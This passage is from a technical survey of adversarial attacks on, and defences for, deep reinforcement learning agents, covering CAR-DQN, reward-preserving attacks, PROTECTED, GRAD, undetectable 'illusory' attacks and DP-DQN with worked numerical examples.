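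How much the theorem matters depends on how often real attacks satisfy its restriction. Li and colleagues argue that the states it rules out are negligible in complex tasks, and they support this with tests using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The argument is plausible for images, because shifting each pixel by 1/255 rarely changes where the ball appears to be, so the correct move stays the same. A false joint angle may change the correct action, because it may be exactly the reading the robot would receive if its leg were in another position. The analysis also assumes a finite set of actions, but the best torque for a robot usually changes a little whenever the state changes.

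More readings can make the restriction harder to satisfy. Suppose the better of two actions depends on whether the sum of 100 independent readings is positive, and each reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 10. An adversary that can change each reading by up to 0.15 can shift the sum by 15. If the readings follow a bell curve, that is enough to make the worse action look better in about 87 per cent of states. Many of these reversals might lose little reward, since two actions are often almost equally good where the choice between them changes. But some lose a lot, as with the car beside the wall, and a learned adversary can steer the victim towards those states even if the victim would seldom reach them by chance.

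DQN already aims for the best ordinary policy, which makes its agents' weakness to attack surprising in light of the theorem. Li and colleagues argue that DQN minimises the wrong kind of error. Training reduces the average gap between the two sides of the recursion for Q\*, and this average can be small even if the error is large at a few observations. Suppose the network is exact at 999 observations near s and overrates a bad action by 5 at one more. The average error is only 0.005, but if the best action is worth 3 more than the bad one, the adversary can show the agent that one observation and make it choose the bad action. Robustness therefore requires a small maximum error, known as the infinity norm of the error.

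Computing the maximum over all states and actions isn't feasible, so CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO minimise a substitute for it, using Q values and action probabilities respectively. Neither alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. Li and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods in Atari games and MuJoCo tasks, both with and without attacks. The 2025 retest did not include either algorithm, so it provides no independent comparison with virtual alternation under adversaries trained with SAC.

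## Is the worst perturbation at every step the right threat to train against?

Most of the defences so far prepare an agent for an adversary that may use its full budget at every step. The usual argument for this standard threat is that it covers all weaker ones, since an adversary that strikes rarely or gently does nothing that the strongest adversary couldn't also do. If N is the set of all adversaries within the budget and N′ is any part of it, then

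min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ≤ min over ν in N′ of J(π, ν)

A policy with a true worst-case return of 50 therefore earns at least 50 on average, whether it faces no attack or any attack within the budget.

This gives the policy a floor, but doesn't show how far above the floor it will perform when attacks are weak or rare. Suppose one policy scores 50 with or without an attack, while another scores 100 without an attack and 40 under the worst one. Training against the worst case favours the first. If attacks hit a fraction p of episodes, the second policy averages

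100(1 − p) + 40p = 100 − 60p

which equals 50 when p = 5/6. The cautious policy therefore has the higher average only if attacks hit more than five episodes in six. The cost of caution in real agents has usually been smaller than in this example: in 2021, the best ATLA agents gave up 6 to 14 per cent of ordinary PPO's natural reward in three of the four robot tasks.

### Attacks that leave the task possible

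A strong adversary can also stop an agent from learning at all. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from badly corrupted observations on open ground, but the same corruption makes crossing the bridge almost impossible, however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if one exists, but if the bridge is the only route, a full-strength adversary leaves it with nothing to learn from.

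Schott and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the attack with the situation. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return still possible after action a in state s without an attack, and Q_worst(s, a) the highest possible against the worst adversary. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

At α = 0, the adversary may use any attack within its budget, while at α = 1 it may use only attacks that leave the best possible return intact. If the best possible return is 10,000 without an attack and 2,000 under the worst attack, setting α to 0.6 guarantees that the agent can still achieve a return of 6,800.

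The choice of α also affects whether the agent learns to avoid danger. In the version of the ledge task where the adversary can reverse only the decision on the ledge, going forward is worth 11 without an attack and −9 under the worst attack, while going to the side is worth 5 either way. If the adversary pushes every value down to its limit, going forward is worth 20α − 9, so the agent goes to the side only if α is below 0.7. The weight κ in WocaR-RL controls the same trade-off and corresponds to (1 − α)/α.

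The perturbation budget still matters under this rule. Schott and colleagues show that if the budget is so large that the worst adversary can destroy all reward everywhere, actions rank the same as they would without an attack. The agent then learns to recover from false readings but never learns to prefer a safer route.

No one can compute these best possible returns for a robot, so the practical method estimates them using a copy of the agent that lags behind the one in training. A gradient-based attack picks the direction of each perturbation. To pick the size, the algorithm checks 40 sizes using a learned value function that takes size as an input, and finds the largest that keeps the predicted return above the limit. It then draws a random size from an exponential distribution, set so that 99 per cent of draws fall below this maximum. The average draw is only about a fifth of the maximum,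 so the training is much milder than the definition suggests.

In experiments on HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues took a pretrained SAC agent and trained it for another 30 million steps under such attacks, with three random seeds per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with a fixed perturbation size resisted perturbations of that size but coped poorly with much larger or smaller ones. Training with random sizes protected agents against a wider range, but agents trained at α = 0.6 did better overall, with and without attacks. At some sizes, an agent trained for those conditions did slightly better.

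An agent trained on large perturbations can fail under small ones. The standard threat covers every weaker attack because its adversary may move the observation by any distance up to the limit, but the fixed-size attack always moved it by the full distance. An agent trained against a fixed-size attack can come to rely on an error of constant size, as the robot in the corridor did when it learned to subtract one from every report. The floor holds only if the training adversary is free to use small perturbations or none.

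All the tests used gradient-based or random perturbations, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.2 in the published comparisons. If the observations were normalised, the usual budget for HalfCheetah would allow a length of up to 0.62. The experiments therefore support this training method as a defence against gradient-based attacks, but they don't show whether the agents would withstand SA-RL or PA-AD.

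### Choosing among several policies

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues that the worst case is uncommon in practice, because an attacker has to get past protected sensors and may lack the computing power to learn the best attack. Its method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies and chooses among them during deployment. With the two policies above, while nobody attacks, the agent could settle on the one that scores 100, then switch to the one that scores 50 during a sustained attack.

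They call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack. Suppose a third policy scores 70 without an attack and 44 with one. Choosing between the first two by coin toss gives averages of 75 and 45, so the third is dominated. Neither of the first two is dominated, because each scores best in one of the two conditions.

Training adds one policy at a time to a set. The adversary looks for the attack under which the new policy most outperforms the best existing one, and PPO trains the new policy to do well under that attack. The adversary therefore searches for attacks that the existing set handles badly and a new policy could handle well, rather than attacks that minimise the agent's return.

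In deployment, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and records the total reward. It divides that reward by the probability of having drawn the policy, which compensates for policies it seldom tries, and adds the result to the policy's running total. Policies with higher totals become more likely in later episodes. This is a standard algorithm called EXP3. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and there are K policies, the expected shortfall per episode over T episodes, compared with the best single policy in the set, is at most

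2H√(K ln K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, the limit is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 0.05H takes 12,800 episodes. In the experiments, the agent did better than this guarantee and identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

Liu and colleagues restrict the choice to a small set of policies because they prove that no algorithm can efficiently adapt over all possible policies. In their proof, the attacker shows the same observation in every state, so the victim has to find the one correct sequence of actions by trial and error. Twenty decisions between two actions give more than a million sequences. The proof requires an attacker that can make very different states look alike, which a small budget may not allow. Liu and colleagues also prove that some tasks with H decisions need a set of 2^H policies to come close to the best response to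 every attack.

The next table compares five policies trained this way with a set of earlier ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO agents. Both sets used the same selection algorithm. The worst score is the lowest of the scores under random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task | Earlier defences, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | Earlier defences, worst score | PROTECTED, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
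| Hopper | 3624 | 3652 | 2442 | 2526 |
| Walker2d | 4193 | 6319 | 3158 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6294 | 7095 | 4328 | 4411 |
| Ant | 5617 | 5769 | 3246 | 4312 |

These scores date from 2024. The new set's worst score was clearly higher in Walker2d and Ant, but its leads in Hopper and HalfCheetah were within the variation between episodes. (Another table in the paper gives 4239 for Walker2d under PA-AD instead of 5803. That table lists the same number and standard deviation for the best WocaR agent, so 4239 is probably a copying error.) All the adversaries were trained with PPO, and the 2025 retest of other defences showed that adversaries trained with SAC can expose weaknesses that PPO-trained ones miss.

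Less caution can't fully explain the result in Walker2d, because the new set also earned far more there without an attack than the undefended PPO agent of 2021, which scored 4472. Liu and colleagues suspect that worst-case training often gets stuck on a poor policy, and that searching for policies that perform differently helps it escape. In support, they found that the best of 21 WocaR agents in Hopper did better under PA-AD than the best of their own, although the median WocaR agent did worse. The new set also had five policies to choose from instead of three.

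PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR. It also needs to measure its reward during deployment, and an attacker who can falsify the sensors may be able to falsify that measurement too. In Ant, PROTECTED earned more on average than single-policy defences when a PA-AD attack switched on and off. But adapting takes many episodes, so switching policies can't help an agent that crashes in the first attacked episode.

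### Perturbations that change gradually

The standard adversary can also push a reading up at one step and down at the next, which most sensor faults don't do. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast and then, a moment later, to the northwest. They keep the ordinary budget and add a limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps. If δₜ = ŝₜ − sₜ is the perturbation at step t, then

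‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. At HalfCheetah's budget of 0.15, a reading then takes at least ten steps to go from the largest upward error to the largest downward error. A constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated sensor, always satisfies the second limit.

Every sequence that meets both limits was already available to the standard adversary, so the exact worst case can't become worse. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR-PPO agent, a trained adversary with ε̄ = 0.02 did more harm than adversaries with looser limits, which must have failed to find stronger attacks that their limits allowed. Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller search space makes a good attack easier to find, and that pushing steadily in one direction makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance. Testers can therefore use gradual perturbations to look for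 weaknesses even if they care only about the standard threat.

Their defence, GRAD, uses a method called policy space response oracles, which keeps a population of agents and a population of adversaries:

1. Play every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game and find an equilibrium, which gives the probability of using each agent and each adversary.
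3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with these probabilities.
4. Train a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way.
5. Add both to the populations and return to step 1.

Keeping old opponents prevents the circling seen in the game of trusting and inverting. Once the populations include an agent that trusts and one that inverts, and an adversary that tells the truth and one that swaps, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one half, which is that game's solution. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches an equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, actions are discrete and each round finds a nearly best response. The proof doesn't cover the robots, because their actions are continuous, and even where it applies, the number of rounds can be exponentially large.

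They report that GRAD's average reward under gradual attacks was 45 per cent higher than the strongest earlier defence's. In another test, each perturbation had to stay close to the average of the previous ten. There, GRAD beat the better of PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO by between 5 per cent (in HalfCheetah) and 36 per cent (in Humanoid). These results also predate the 2025 retest. Part of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps in the three smaller tasks and 20 million in Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million.

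### Attacks that look like normal operation

A victim may still notice a perturbation whose size or speed is limited. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) limits how easily the victim could detect the attack. It requires the KL divergence between the distributions of observation and action histories with and without the adversary to stay below a threshold. When the divergence is zero, even an ideal detector can only guess whether an attack is under way.

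Their simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the right action for the state. Without an attack, the victim earns 1 on average. An ordinary adversary always shows the wrong state and reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 twice as often as it should. Over 30 episodes, it would see state 1 about 20 times instead of about 10.

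An undetectable adversary always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, but shows state 1 only half the time when the true state is 2. The victim still sees state 1 in a third of episodes, as it would without an attack. It acts correctly only when state 2 is both true and displayed, and its average return is 1/6. (The published returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 0.5 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action.) Avoiding detection reduces the damage the adversary can do by a sixth.

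This adversary can deceive the victim undetected only if the environment has some randomness. If the starting state and every transition were certain, the victim could predict exactly what it should see, so any false observation would be detectable. The adversary also has to take the victim's whole history into account, as it does against any victim with memory. To train it, Franzmeyer and colleagues add a penalty for detectability and raise the penalty's weight whenever the divergence exceeds the threshold. They report that the resulting attacks were much harder to detect, both for automated detectors and for people in a small study.

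The standard threat doesn't always cover these perturbations, because they may be large. A robot that withstands every error of up to 0.15 may still fail under a plausible error of 1. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest handling small perturbations with robust policies and large ones with detectors that trigger emergency measures. Their attack targets the detectors. They also assume that the victim can't independently measure its reward during an attack, and PROTECTED's way of choosing policies wouldn't work under that condition.

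### Inferring the true state from the history

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong, but an agent with memory can also rule out some of the possible true states, as the robot in the corridor did. It can then choose the action with the best worst-case value over the states that remain, instead of over every state within the budget of its latest observation.

Suppose a vehicle's position changes by at most 0.05 per step and an adversary can shift each reading by at most 0.15. A reading of 0.40 puts the vehicle between 0.25 and 0.55, so one step later it must be between 0.20 and 0.60. If the next reading is 0.60, that reading alone allows positions from 0.45 to 0.75, but the two readings together narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.60. If there is a wall at 0.70, a cautious agent without memory has to brake, while one with memory can safely drive on for another step. Memory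 therefore reduces the performance an agent loses by being cautious, as well as the harm from an attack.

If the second reading is 0.42 instead, it allows positions from 0.27 to 0.57. All of these were already possible, so the first reading rules out nothing. An adversary can produce such readings by keeping its error nearly constant. Inference from history therefore helps most against perturbations that change abruptly, and least against the gradual, statistically plausible attacks described above. Training an adversary against an agent with memory favors such attacks even if no rule requires them.

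This limit also appears with images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DP-DQN, a defence that models beliefs about the true state by removing noise from what the agent sees. The paper reports that defences of this kind withstand PA-AD and projected gradient descent, which add noise to an image but can barely change what it shows. It also reports that these defences fail against its own attack, which generates realistic images that fit the agent's earlier observations. For example, a car might see an empty crossing where a pedestrian is standing.
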